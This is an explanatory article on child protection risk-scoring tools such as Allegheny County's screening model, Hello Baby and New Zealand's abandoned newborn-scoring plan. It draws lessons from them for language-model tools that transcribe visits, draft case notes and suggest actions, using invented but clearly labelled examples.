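# What predictive risk tools in child protection teach about casework systems built on language models

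## Child protection decisions, risk scores and language models

Public child protection agencies take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, decide which to investigate, and step in when they find a child in danger. In the United States, states and counties run these agencies. In England, local councils do this work and call it children's social care. Since 2012, agencies in several countries have considered, tested, adopted and withdrawn predictive risk models, which use statistics and administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to experience a later event, such as removal from home. Agencies are now also adopting software built on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT). This software transcribes visits, drafts case notes, summarises family histories and sometimes suggests what to do.

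The risk models have a decade of evaluation behind them, much of it from one county in Pennsylvania. How much of that experience applies to a language-model system depends first on where in its work an agency uses each kind of software, and on what each produces.

### From a phone call to a closed case

Suppose a family has two children, aged nine and six. A teacher phones the child protection agency because the younger child comes to school hungry and talks about nights with no adult at home. Her call is a referral, a report that a child may be abused or neglected. In Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, a call screener records the incident, the allegations, the children, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else involved. According to an April 2024 paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services on its risk tool, the call screening unit then checks the details with the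 caller and against official data, adds household members the caller left out, and looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, a store of administrative records from many services.

The next step is screening, the decision to investigate the referral (screen it in) or not (screen it out). Call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 of these decisions a day. Pennsylvania law leaves the choice to the county for general protective service referrals, and the teacher's call would probably count as one. If the agency screens the call out, nobody visits. The referral stays on record, though, and earlier referrals are among the facts that the county's risk model uses the next time someone calls.

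If the agency screens it in, an investigator visits the home, talks to the mother and the children, and writes case notes and an assessment of whether abuse or neglect took place. The investigator and a supervisor then close the matter or open a case, which brings services, further visits and a written plan. If the agency comes to think that the children cannot safely stay, it files a report with a court, and a judge decides whether to remove them from home and place them in foster or other care. The judge has never been to the flat, and much of what the judge knows about it comes from the agency's documents and testimony about them. English councils follow a broadly similar process under other names, and a court also makes the final decision on care orders there.

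### How the Allegheny tool scores a referral

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) informs one step in this process, the screening decision. The county opened a procurement for the tool in 2014 with a foundation's support, and a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology won the contract. The county began using the tool in August 2016, after New Zealand's government had halted a study of a similar model. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department calls the AFST the first tool of its kind in child welfare decisions.

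The developers worked from nearly 77,000 referrals that the county had received between 2010 and 2014. For these they had about 800 data features, facts already in the county's systems when a screener had to decide, and a record of what happened to the children afterwards. The developers used the model to find which features best predicted those later events. Its first version predicted both removal and a repeat referral, but later versions predict only removal. The county's web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 paper describes it more exactly as the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report.

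Once the referral record is complete, the screener runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software sets the default decision to screen in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software sets the default to screen out. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and no default. Supervisors can override either default, and according to the county they do so regularly.

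Suppose the teacher's referral scores 14. The screener sees the score and has to decide for herself whether to investigate. If the referral scored 19, she would see no number, and the software would default to an investigation. If it scored 10, she would see the number with no default, because the low-risk protocol requires all the children to be seven or older and one is six. Had the same call come a year later, also with a score of 10, the software would have set it to screen out. The county's leadership chose the thresholds and age rules as a matter of policy and has changed them over time. They are not part of the statistical model, so an agency that copies the model still has to write its own.

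Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so the county concludes that it does not affect their assessments or the decisions to open a case or remove a child. The score has no direct effect on these steps, but it affects all of them indirectly because it is used in screening, which determines which families are assessed.

Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had no assessment tool. They had to review the relevant records before deciding, but could not get through everything available, and different screeners made different decisions. The county reports that nearly half of the referrals with the lowest risk were investigated, while a quarter of those with the highest risk were not. "Risk" here appears to mean the score that the model would have given. If so, the figures directly show how often screeners and the model disagreed, but how often the screeners were wrong can only be inferred.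 Most other American agencies rely on questionnaires that a worker fills in by hand. A version of the best known, Structured Decision Making, is used in about two thirds of states.

### Four jobs for a language model

In the teacher's case, a language-model system would be used mostly after the AFST's role ends. Suppose the investigator visits with a recording app running on her phone. The table gives invented examples of what software might produce from that visit, depending on the job the agency has given it.

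| Function | What the software works from | Example of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and summarising | The recording | "Mother said she works two night shifts a week and a neighbour looks in. The six-year-old had a bruise on his shin and said he fell off his scooter." |
| Drafting notes and reports | The transcript and the agency's template | "Supervision: Mother leaves the children without an adult overnight. She accepts that this is unsafe and has agreed to find a sitter." |
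| Searching a case history | The family's file and a question from the worker | "Yes, there was an earlier concern about supervision. In 2023 a neighbour reported the older child alone in the evening. The agency screened that referral out." |
| Recommending an action | Any of the above | "Refer the mother for help with night-time childcare. Visit again within 14 days. Consider a written safety plan." |

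The step from the first row to the second is larger than it looks. The summary reports what people said, while the draft presents as fact that the mother leaves the children without an adult, even though a neighbour looks in. The draft also describes her as accepting that this is unsafe, a judgement about her attitude that a court might weigh heavily. She may have accepted it, but someone who was in the room has to confirm that.

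Products on the market often combine the first two jobs. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that automatically record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. The British company Beam sells Magic Notes and Magic Reports in one suite, and lists summaries and reports "in bespoke structure" among the features. A council that thinks it has bought a transcription tool may well have bought one that also drafts, and should test the drafting too.

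Search helps workers find information in a family's records. CYP Now's *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency* explains that a family's history sits in case notes, forms, assessments and uploaded images in incompatible formats, so a worker who wants one fact may have to look in several places. Recommendation is the function with the least public documentation, and its boundaries are unclear. In *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), Britain's Department of Health and Social Care lists "identifying gaps in support" as an everyday task alongside transcription and search, but telling a worker that a family lacks some form of support comes close to recommending that she arrange it.

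### A number and a draft

An AFST score is a single number that refers to a definite outcome. Two years after the call, the county can look up whether a judge ordered removal, and across thousands of referrals it can calculate how often removal followed high scores and how often it followed low ones. Scores have a fixed meaning only within one version of the model. Because the county has changed the target since 2016, an 18 from the first year and an 18 from 2020 don't measure quite the same thing. Within a version, the same data give the same score, and screeners have made use of this. The county's paper describes a study by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which staff, who did not know how the tool arrived at its scores, reran it with slightly different data to see what would change.

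A drafted note contains many claims to check rather than a single quantity, and each can be right or wrong: who works nights, how often, which child had the bruise, which leg it was on, what he said about it. A page of notes might hold 40 claims. If each had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of a page without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent, so about one page in three would contain an error. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but many documents could still contain errors when a supplier's system is "99 per cent accurate". That figure also does not distinguish an error about which leg was bruised, which may not matter, from an error about which child was bruised, which does. The calculation covers only fabrication, meaning a statement that the source does not support, and similar errors in what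 the page contains. It does not count omissions, where a fact that matters to the case is missing from the text.

Later events do not help find these errors. Knowing that the two children are in foster care a year from now would not show whether their mother mentioned a neighbour on Tuesday. Only the recording or the memory of those present can settle that, and once the agency deletes the recording, only memory is left. How long the agency keeps the audio therefore affects whether anyone can measure accuracy, as well as privacy.

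Drafts also vary from run to run. A language model produces text in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same recording can therefore produce two notes that differ in wording and sometimes in which facts they include. Suppliers can reduce this randomness, but they also replace the underlying model from time to time, and an agency's earlier test results may not apply to the new one.

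Where the output ends up probably matters most for families. The AFST's score is used only at intake, but a note becomes the agency's account of the visit once the investigator approves it. Her supervisor reads it, a lawyer may quote it to the judge, and the screener who takes the next call about the family may find it in the file. A search tool may also retrieve it and give a new worker a summary of a history that software partly wrote. An error in the note can therefore reach decisions that the AFST's designers deliberately kept the score away from.

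Recommendations fall somewhere between the two. A suggestion to visit within 14 days, or a "high risk" label, is as short as a score, but it lacks a score's definition unless someone has specified which event "high" refers to and over what period, and has tested the label on past cases. A language model will produce such a label on request even if nobody has done this.

### Adoption in the United States and Britain

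Most child protection agencies in the United States still do not use predictive risk models, and the federal government wants more of them to. Allegheny's paper lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the other users of decision aids. On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered grants to state, territorial and tribal agencies (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). The grants are for building risk models on the agencies' own data, training staff, setting up governance, consulting communities and evaluating the results. ACF expects the models to identify low-risk families who can safely be diverted from the system and to flag high-risk cases for immediate attention. StateScoop named the ten recipients: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia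 and the Muscogee Creek Nation.

Each receives roughly $600,000, the maximum under *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), for a three-year pilot expected to start on 30 September 2026. That is about $200,000 a year for the whole list of tasks. Allegheny needed about two years from opening its procurement to first use. A state that takes as long will have about a year of live scores when the grant ends, which is too short to observe a two-year outcome like Allegheny's.

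The Administration for Children and Families presents the grants as carrying out an executive order that President Trump signed on 13 November 2025, according to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Fosters the Future for American Children and Families* (2025). The order calls for more use of predictive analytics and AI, but the relevant clause in the White House's *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* lists the purposes as recruiting and keeping caregivers, matching them with children, and putting federal money to the best use. The list does not include deciding which families to investigate. Extending the clause from matching foster homes to scoring families at least goes beyond what it spells out, and may be the agency's own interpretation.

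Language models have spread much less formally. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 American social workers between October 2025 and February 2026, in partnership with the National Association of Social Workers. They found that 63.5 per cent had used AI in their current role, as had 60.6 per cent of those in child welfare and family services. The most common uses were correspondence and reporting (32.5 per cent) and clinical documentation (29.1 per cent). Predictive analytics for risk assessment was much less common (4.2 per cent). More than half the sample worked in clinical mental health, so the child welfare figure is based on a small part of the sample, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

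The survey's figures on products deserve more attention from managers than its headline result. It found that 44.7 per cent used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, while 11.9 per cent used products made for human services. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned research in spring 2025 and summarises it in *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. Of the 155 social workers in that research, 40 per cent had used AI at their employer's direction and 24 per cent had used generative AI without being directed to. An agency can therefore have text from a language model in its files without having bought a system.

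British councils are already buying AI tools for social care. The Christian campaign group CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in adults' and children's social care. Beam, a supplier, says it works with over 100 local authorities across all its services. A survey cited by CYP Now found that around a third of councils use some form of AI in children's services. These figures count different things, so they are not directly comparable. In the trade magazine Community Care, *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports that 30 per cent of the 861 practitioners who answered a 2025 poll used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21 per cent in a similar poll the year before.

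When Britain's Department for Education opened a call for evidence in March 2026, it acknowledged in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it had "limited information" on how the technology was being used in practice. By November, *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026), Social Finance's summary of discussion groups that the department had paid for, reported that thousands of British social workers and managers were using AI every day. It also reported that councils were already working on "task-specific AI agents", software that carries out a chain of steps by itself. On 20 November the department and its health counterpart published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which is non-statutory and is the first national guidance to cover both children's and adults' services.

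## Choosing the decision to support and the outcome to aim at

An agency that commissions a risk model has to decide which decision the score will inform and which recorded event the model will predict. Allegheny County's 2014 tender left both open. In mid-2015 the county and its researchers chose the screening decision at the hotline. They had the model look two years ahead because screeners already concentrated on the immediate incident. They borrowed the idea from hospitals, where a readmission score prompts a doctor to look beyond the current illness.

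### Why the models predict recorded events

A screener wants to know whether a child will come to harm if the agency does nothing. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) explains why no model can learn this directly. Training one would require records of children whom the agency left alone after a referral, and no such records exist. Allegheny investigated about half of the referred children, and its actions then changed what happened to them (statisticians call such outcomes selective labels). Much abuse is also never recorded.

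So developers use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm. Deaths and critical injuries are the least ambiguous proxies, but Allegheny's developers found only 21 children in about five years who died or were critically injured more than 50 days after a call. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, by Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, had used substantiation, an official finding that abuse or neglect took place, as the target in modelling New Zealand newborns. But substantiation had no very meaningful definition for the neglect-type referrals that make up most of Allegheny's calls. The remaining options were re-referral (a new report about the same child) and removal from the home.

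All of these events partly record what adults did. A re-referral happens only if someone reports the family again. If the hungry six-year-old's teacher calls again in the spring, the county's data will show a re-referral whether or not his mother has found a sitter. Substantiation records an investigator's conclusion, and removal records an agency request that a judge granted.

### From two targets to one

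Version 1 of the AFST, in use until November 2018, had two models. One estimated the chance of removal within two years if the county screened the child in, and the other estimated the chance of a re-referral within two years if it screened the child out. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. Suppose the six-year-old scored 8 for removal and 11 for re-referral, and his sibling scored 10 and 16. The screener would see 16 but couldn't tell from the screen whether it was a score for re-referral or removal. Only the removal score could trigger the default to investigate.

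Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives several reasons for dropping re-referral from version 2. High re-referral scores could come from custody disputes and other situations where people call repeatedly about the same issue. Black children were more over-represented in incoming referrals than at any later step, so a model of future referrals carried that disparity forward. Screeners did not think the calls with high re-referral scores were the ones to investigate. When the builders compared scores with hospital records, the re-referral score added nothing to the removal score.

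The re-referral model predicted its event nearly as well as the removal model did, but re-referral was the wrong event for the decision. Its reported AUC was about 0.72, against 0.76 for the removal model. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random child who had the event above a random child who did not.

Later versions have continued to predict only removal. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes version 3, which screeners began using in July 2019, as still the latest. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services raised the possibility of showing screeners separate scores for different outcomes. This would bring back a second target while letting screeners see which outcome each score refers to.

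### Is removal the agency's own decision?

The objection to re-referral also applies at least partly to removal. The builders themselves say that a model trained on removals may be predicting "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying danger to the child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that removal is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare system because a judge makes the decision and the parents, children and county all have lawyers.

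Removal is a better target than an investigator's opinion because a judge rules on it. But the judge rules only on cases the agency brings and relies largely on the agency's evidence. Among children in referrals from 2010 to 2014, 13 per cent of those screened in for investigation were in care within two years, compared with 5 per cent of those screened out. Some of that gap must come from screeners correctly identifying the more dangerous cases, and some may come from investigation itself, since an investigator who visits can find grounds for removal that nobody would otherwise have seen.

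Better evidence comes from Michigan, where calls are assigned to screeners and investigators almost at random. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) made use of this in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the study found that calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

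The choice of target also affects how researchers count mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues define false positives and false negatives by whether the child is later removed from home. By that definition, if the agency investigates a high-scoring family and wrongly removes the children, the case counts as a correct warning.

### Checking the scores against hospital injuries

The builders responded mainly by testing the scores against events that the agency does not decide. They worked with two doctors from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh to link the county's referrals to the hospital's emergency visits and admissions. About a quarter of the 64,371 referred children had at least one visit or admission. Of the children who scored 20 for removal, 3.14 per cent had gone to the hospital after a physical assault, compared with 0.18 per cent of those who scored 1. For self-inflicted injuries,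 the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 per cent. The difference was much smaller for accidental falls, which happen to most children, at 5.25 and 3.79 per cent.

That pattern is encouraging, but this first check had a flaw. It used each child's highest score ever and counted hospital visits from both before and after the referral. A doctor who treats an assaulted child may also phone the hotline, and in that case the injury led to the score. For version 2, the builders also ran a check that counted only visits after the referral and compared high-risk referrals, about a quarter of the total, with all others. The table shows the odds ratios that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published. A value of 1 means that high-risk children had the same odds of the event as the other children.

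| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer is included as a placebo outcome because a risk score should not predict it. A link would suggest that high-scoring children simply come to this hospital more often. The builders saw no strong link and concluded that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries. But in their own figures for children who are not Black, the cancer ratio is statistically significant and slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury.

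The journal version of the study, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020), reports results more favourable to the tool. Children in the top 5 per cent of scores had 2.0 abuse-related hospital visits per 100 children, compared with 0.2 for those in the bottom half. The study found no link between scores and cancer. Together, the checks make it hard to argue that the score reflects only the agency's habits.

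The hospital checks don't show that the score reflects danger equally well for all children. The link with injuries is weaker for Black children, which the builders interpret as a sign that the system may be under-protecting White children. It could also mean that Black children's scores depend more on past contact with agencies and less on danger at home, and hospital records alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The checks also provide little evidence about the worst cases. The builders could score an earlier call for 18 of the 21 children who later died or suffered critical injuries, and half of those calls scored below 15.

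### Using a score to offer help

A score can predict danger accurately and still be used for the wrong decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that staff followed the high-risk default in only about 61 per cent of cases, partly because many of the children were older and screeners did not feel the allegations amounted to abuse or neglect. These teenagers had long histories with the agency, and hospital data confirmed that they faced a raised risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county wondered whether to steer them to other support, but the AFST could not help with that because it informs only the screening decision.

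Hello Baby, which the county launched as a pilot in September 2020, makes some support available to every family with a newborn and uses a predictive model to decide which families to offer the most. The model sorts families into three tiers, and community organisations approach those in the top 5 per cent to offer intensive services. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) built the model from the records of 52,520 births, as they describe in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*. Its target is removal before the child's third birthday, so the county uses nearly the same proxy for a very different purpose.

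In the test data, 19.9 per cent of children in the top group were removed by age three (the precision), and they accounted for 54.1 per cent of all removals (the recall). The paper swaps these two labels. About four in five families in the top group therefore did not lose a child to care by that age. At the hotline, a false alarm can lead to an investigation. In Hello Baby, the family receives an offer it can refuse, and the builders regard such errors mainly as a waste of scarce places.

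The county scores families unless they opt out. At the hospital, staff tell the mother that the county will use its records to work out what she is eligible for, and give her a postcard to send back if she objects. If she does nothing, the county runs the model about six weeks after the birth. She must still agree before any service starts. The county prefers this to waiting for requests because the usual routes depend on families or their providers knowing that the programme exists (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020).

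Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the tool, told TalkPoverty (2019) that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish". That is a fair description of the services, but it is harder to defend for the scoring, since a mother with a six-week-old baby may not have read the postcard. NCCPR, a campaign group that opposes much of what child protection agencies do, argues that the opt-out fails the conditions set in one of the programme's ethics reviews.

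The county has tried to keep the programme separate from investigation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) tells parents that only the person who runs the model sees the result. *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020), the county's written policy, states that opting out or refusing services will not affect a family's child welfare case. According to *Hello Baby*, a sympathetic blog post by Child Welfare Monitor, the county does not keep the scores on file or use them for child welfare purposes. These rules cover the score, but a home visitor who sees something alarming can still phone the hotline. The same department runs both the programme and child welfare, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) acknowledges that new mothers often hesitate to ask for help if they think it could lead to child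 welfare involvement.

Removal also fits this use less well than it first appears. An agency deciding which families to offer help would ideally know which ones would do better with it, and those may not be the families at highest risk. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that their case for the model assumes prevention programmes work for very high-risk families. They add that the county is still designing a programme to meet those families' needs.

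### What replaces the target when the output is text

In a drafting system, the template, the prompt, the examples and the model's training all affect what the draft contains, and different organisations control them. A buyer could easily miss that these choices set an outcome to aim at, because the system has no field marked "outcome".

The template is the set of headings that the draft must fill, and the agency usually owns it. A fact that fits no heading is likely to be left out. The prompt is the instruction that the software sends to the model with the transcript, such as "Write a concise case note, focusing on safeguarding concerns." The supplier often writes it, and the social worker may never see it. The word "focusing" in that prompt helps determine which facts count, much as the choice of removal as the outcome to predict did for the AFST.

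When a supplier puts past notes into the prompt as examples, or uses them to adjust the model, the drafts come to resemble what earlier workers wrote and earlier managers approved. The AFST has a similar problem because it learns from earlier removals. If those workers seldom recorded what fathers said, the drafts will probably seldom include it either.

Before any of this, a developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text, then adjusts it towards answers that human raters or other models prefer. Few of those judgements will have concerned child protection records. A rater may well prefer a smooth paragraph to one that preserves a mother's contradictory answers about who was at home, even though an investigator may need to see the contradiction. Suppliers can also add their own target. If a supplier tunes its product so that workers edit the drafts less, it is aiming for text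 that workers accept, and tired workers may accept drafts that are inaccurate.

When the county changed the outcome the AFST predicts, it published the change and its reasons, so outsiders could challenge the decision. But a supplier of a system built on a language model can change the prompt in an afternoon without telling anyone. An agency that wants comparable control needs the prompt, the template and a description of the examples in writing before it signs the contract.

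### One visit through two templates

Suppose the investigator who visits the family types these notes, which are invented:

> The mother works Tuesday and Friday nights. The children are alone and asleep then, except when a neighbour looks in at about 11. The mother has asked her sister to sleep over, but her sister hasn't answered yet. There isn't much in the fridge, and payday is tomorrow. The neighbour feeds the children some evenings. The six-year-old has a bruise on the shin, reportedly from a scooter. The nine-year-old knows the neighbour's number and recited it. Both children went to their mother for a cuddle.

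The software drafts a record from them twice, first using a template with headings for concerns and injuries, then using one that adds the heading "Strengths and supports".

| Heading | Template built on risks | Template with strengths added |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | The children, aged nine and six, are alone overnight twice a week. There was little food in the home. | The same |
| Injuries | The six-year-old has a bruise on his shin. He says he fell off a scooter. | The same |
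| Strengths and supports | No such heading | A neighbour checks on the children at about 11 and sometimes feeds them. The nine-year-old knows her number. Mother has arranged for her sister to stay overnight. Both children went to their mother for comfort. |

The notes support every sentence in the shorter record, so a reviewer looking for fabrication would pass it. But the record omits the neighbour, so a supervisor reading it would probably think the family was more isolated than the investigator found.

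The longer record contains a false statement. The mother has asked her sister, who has not replied, but the draft records this as an arrangement. The example is invented, but this is the kind of mistake to expect when the software has to fill in a heading and the source contains only half of the information. The false statement is more dangerous than the omission if the supervisor closes the case in the belief that an aunt will be there on Friday night. The instructions for a strengths heading therefore need to let the software write "nothing recorded" and make it keep plans separate from things that have happened.

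As with the AFST, the right template depends on the decision the record will support. For a decision tonight about whether the children are safe, the neighbour and the sister may matter more than anything else on the page. Before buying, an agency can test this cheaply by running a dozen recorded visits through both templates and asking the investigators who were there which facts they would want a judge to have. If a fact they name appears under only one template, the choice of heading determines whether the judge will read it.

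### When a summary becomes a recommendation

A change to the prompt can make the software start advising on a case, even though the agency has bought nothing new and the product has the same name. If somebody adds "list concerns in order of seriousness", the draft might open with "Main concern: overnight supervision". If they also add "suggest next steps", it might end with "Consider a written safety plan".

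A reader can catch most shifts from summary to recommendation by asking whether someone with only the recording and the file could determine if a sentence is true. If they could, the sentence is a summary. If the answer also depends on how much risk the agency tolerates or what it thinks families ought to have, the sentence is a recommendation.

| Sentence in the draft | Could the recording or file settle it? | Function |
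|---|---|---|
| "Mother works two nights a week." | Yes | Summary |
| "The investigator told Mother she would return within 14 days." | Yes, a person made that decision aloud | Summary |
| "The main concern is overnight supervision." | No, unless someone at the visit said so | Recommendation |
| "The family lacks childcare support." | No, it depends on what support the agency expects a family to have | Recommendation |
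| "Visit again within 14 days." | No | Recommendation |

The order of the sentences needs a separate check, because a list of true statements can still rank them. Sorting concerns by seriousness, or keeping only the top three, involves a judgement that can't be seen in any single sentence. To test whether the ranking influences the decision, a reviewer can restore the omitted items, put the whole list in the order the items came up at the visit, and see whether a supervisor would act differently.

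The question helps an agency see when to ask for the definition and testing that a "high risk" label needs. The agency should also settle, as Allegheny had to, which decision the output informs and who may see it. The phrase "main concern" usually appears without any of these safeguards, at the top of a note that everyone on the case will read. Asking the question will not make a drafting tool neutral, because every summary includes some facts and leaves out others.

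Agencies may also find new uses for a score. In 2019 Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it would explore using the AFST to set response times and staffing for investigations, to choose cases for quality review, to alert investigators' supervisors, and perhaps to replace the risk assessment that the state requires. Five years later the county still did not show the score to investigators and caseworkers. Doing so would have required a decision by the county's leaders and a change to who could open which screen. With a drafting tool, a supplier can make an equivalent change with one line in an update. A contract can require the agency's approval for any change to the prompt or template, and the agency can ask the same question of a sample of new drafts after each change.

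## Consulting families, communities and caseworkers

An agency that controls its own template and prompt still has to decide whose opinion of them counts. New Zealand's government faced an early version of this problem with a predictive risk model. In 2011 it published a consultation paper on vulnerable children, which asked 43 questions and drew almost 10,000 responses. According to *Not on My Watch!*, Ballantyne's 2021 thesis on the episode, the paper did not mention predictive modelling, although there is evidence that the Ministry of Social Development had been working on it since at least 2010. The public first read about the model in October 2012, in a White Paper setting out the government's plans.

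### New Zealand's proposal to score newborns

Under the White Paper's plan, software would score young children using records the state already held. The details of any child who scored above a threshold would go to a local Children's Team of health, education, welfare and justice professionals, who could offer the family support. The threshold would be just below the level at which the child protection agency had to step in. A child could therefore get a high score even if no one had ever reported the family.

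A University of Auckland team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who later built Allegheny's tool, had made the prototype, which covered only children whose families claimed benefits. The ministry's researchers then tried a version for nearly all newborns. They reported in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) that this could be done, though about seven in ten of the children the model flagged would have no official finding of maltreatment by age five. They advised against making the model the only route to a Children's Team.

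The ministry also commissioned two ethics reviews. Tim Dare, a philosopher at the same university, wrote the general one, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013). He found the model ethically justified provided the ministry addressed 17 recommendations. One was that families should be free to turn down any help, since they had done nothing wrong and most never would. Dare did not treat any right as automatically overriding the others. He argued that a child's right to protection can conflict with a parent's right to privacy, so someone has to balance them. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it leaves open who should balance these rights, a role this plan gave to the ministry.

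### The Māori ethics review

Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people, had the most to gain or lose from the plan. Māori children made up 61 per cent of those with a finding of maltreatment by the age of two, and would have made up 69 per cent of the 3,000 children with the highest scores. The second review, *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-Born Children* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013), assessed the plan against Te Ara Tika, a Māori framework for research ethics.

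The review's main concern was "hyper-vigilance". Even if the model is right about how risk is distributed and does not over-identify Māori, the families it flags will see more social workers, and closer scrutiny makes it more likely that social workers will find fault with them. Some of those findings will protect a child, while others will be false accusations or lead to wrongful removals. Both kinds of finding would mostly affect Māori families, who already associate child welfare agencies with generations of child removal.

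The review also estimated, as the model's supporters had not, that about 2,000 Māori babies a year would count as high risk, and that they could take up the entire Māori workforce available for preventive services. Identifying families without having services to offer them would stigmatise them without helping them. Blank and colleagues therefore wanted the gaps in services analysed before any consultation, and then wide consultation with Māori, including a chance for iwi (tribes) to validate the model.

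Te Ara Tika has three levels of ethical standard, and the highest requires Māori governance and control. The reviewers did not assess the plan against that level because they considered it "unobtainable" for a tool run by a government department. Instead, they asked for Māori seats on the project's governing groups or a separate Māori oversight body. Two of the six reviewers were Vaithianathan, who had built the model, and Dare, who had just approved it with conditions. Their involvement doesn't make the review wrong or a whitewash, but an agency copying the process should choose reviewers with no stake in the tool.

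Cindy Blackstock, a First Nations scholar and children's advocate in Canada, had two weeks to comment on a draft review. In *An Analysis of the Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling*, Blackstock (2013) agreed that more consultation was essential but called for free, prior and informed consent, the standard in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Requiring consent would prevent an agency from going ahead over a community's objections, which consultation alone allows. Blackstock also noted that the model counted risks but apparently no protective factors, such as a strong cultural identity. The final review took up several of her points, but its formal recommendations still asked for consultation rather than consent.

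### The plan to watch 60,000 babies

A proposal for an observational study followed in November 2014. The ministry would score all of the roughly 60,000 children born in 2015 and update their linked records every week or fortnight. Nobody would act on the scores, but after two years the ministry would check which children had come to the authorities' attention.

The ministry's reason was that it wanted to know whether the model worked before anyone relied on it. Earlier tests had used old records, and a live test would also expose technical faults. Another argument, a statistical one, is that helping the high-scoring families would have changed the outcomes officials were trying to predict.

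The new Minister for Social Development, Anne Tolley, received the plan in a briefing that required her only to note progress. She wrote on it "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and ordered work to stop. She thought the ministry was proposing to withhold help from children at risk. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, thought so too, and told RNZ that no ethics committee in the country would accept this (*Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*, 2015).

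They seem to have been mistaken about this. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* explains that agencies would have kept responding to reports as usual and that every child would have received the normal range of support. Dare made the same point in the press. But the Ministry conceded in the briefing that information about a child at very high risk could sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it, a concern that is harder to answer.

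Vaithianathan objected to the study for this reason. She told RNZ that there would be tragedies among the babies, and that she did not know how officials would explain that "we knew they were high risk at birth". She also doubted that officials would learn much from the study that they could not learn from old records. Her objection is a good one, but it does not rule out every live test. Susan Morton, who ran a long-term study of 7,000 New Zealand children, said her team had a procedure for bringing in services when a family seemed to be at risk. The ministry could have written a similar rule for the babies with the highest scores, though stepping in would have distorted the result somewhat.

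McLean reports in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that the ministry commissioned two academics to give the ethics committee differing views. Aron Shlonsky of the University of Melbourne found the protocol "very compelling". Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, thought the whole project should stop, because the causes of abuse centred on poverty and predicting abuse slightly better would do nothing about them.

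The parents of the 60,000 babies in the study were not involved in these decisions, and the ministry had asked the ethics committee to hear its application in secret. The ministry said it had presented the work to expert forums, advisory groups and a Māori reference group over two years. This was consultation of a kind, though mostly with professionals. Tolley, the minister, stopped the study in November 2014 because she happened to read her briefing closely and disliked it, but the public did not learn of her decision until July 2015. The study might well have gone ahead if her predecessor had kept the job.

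In interviews for *Governing by Algorithm?*, a teaching case for public managers (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), the people in charge later described what they had learned. Tolley said officials and academics had developed the model "with no real appreciation of what's happening on the ground". Brendan Boyle, then the ministry's chief executive, said social workers had been hard to engage when his team talked about a "background risk indicator" and more receptive when it talked about directing scarce help to the right families. This is useful advice on explaining a tool, but his team had changed only its description of the model.

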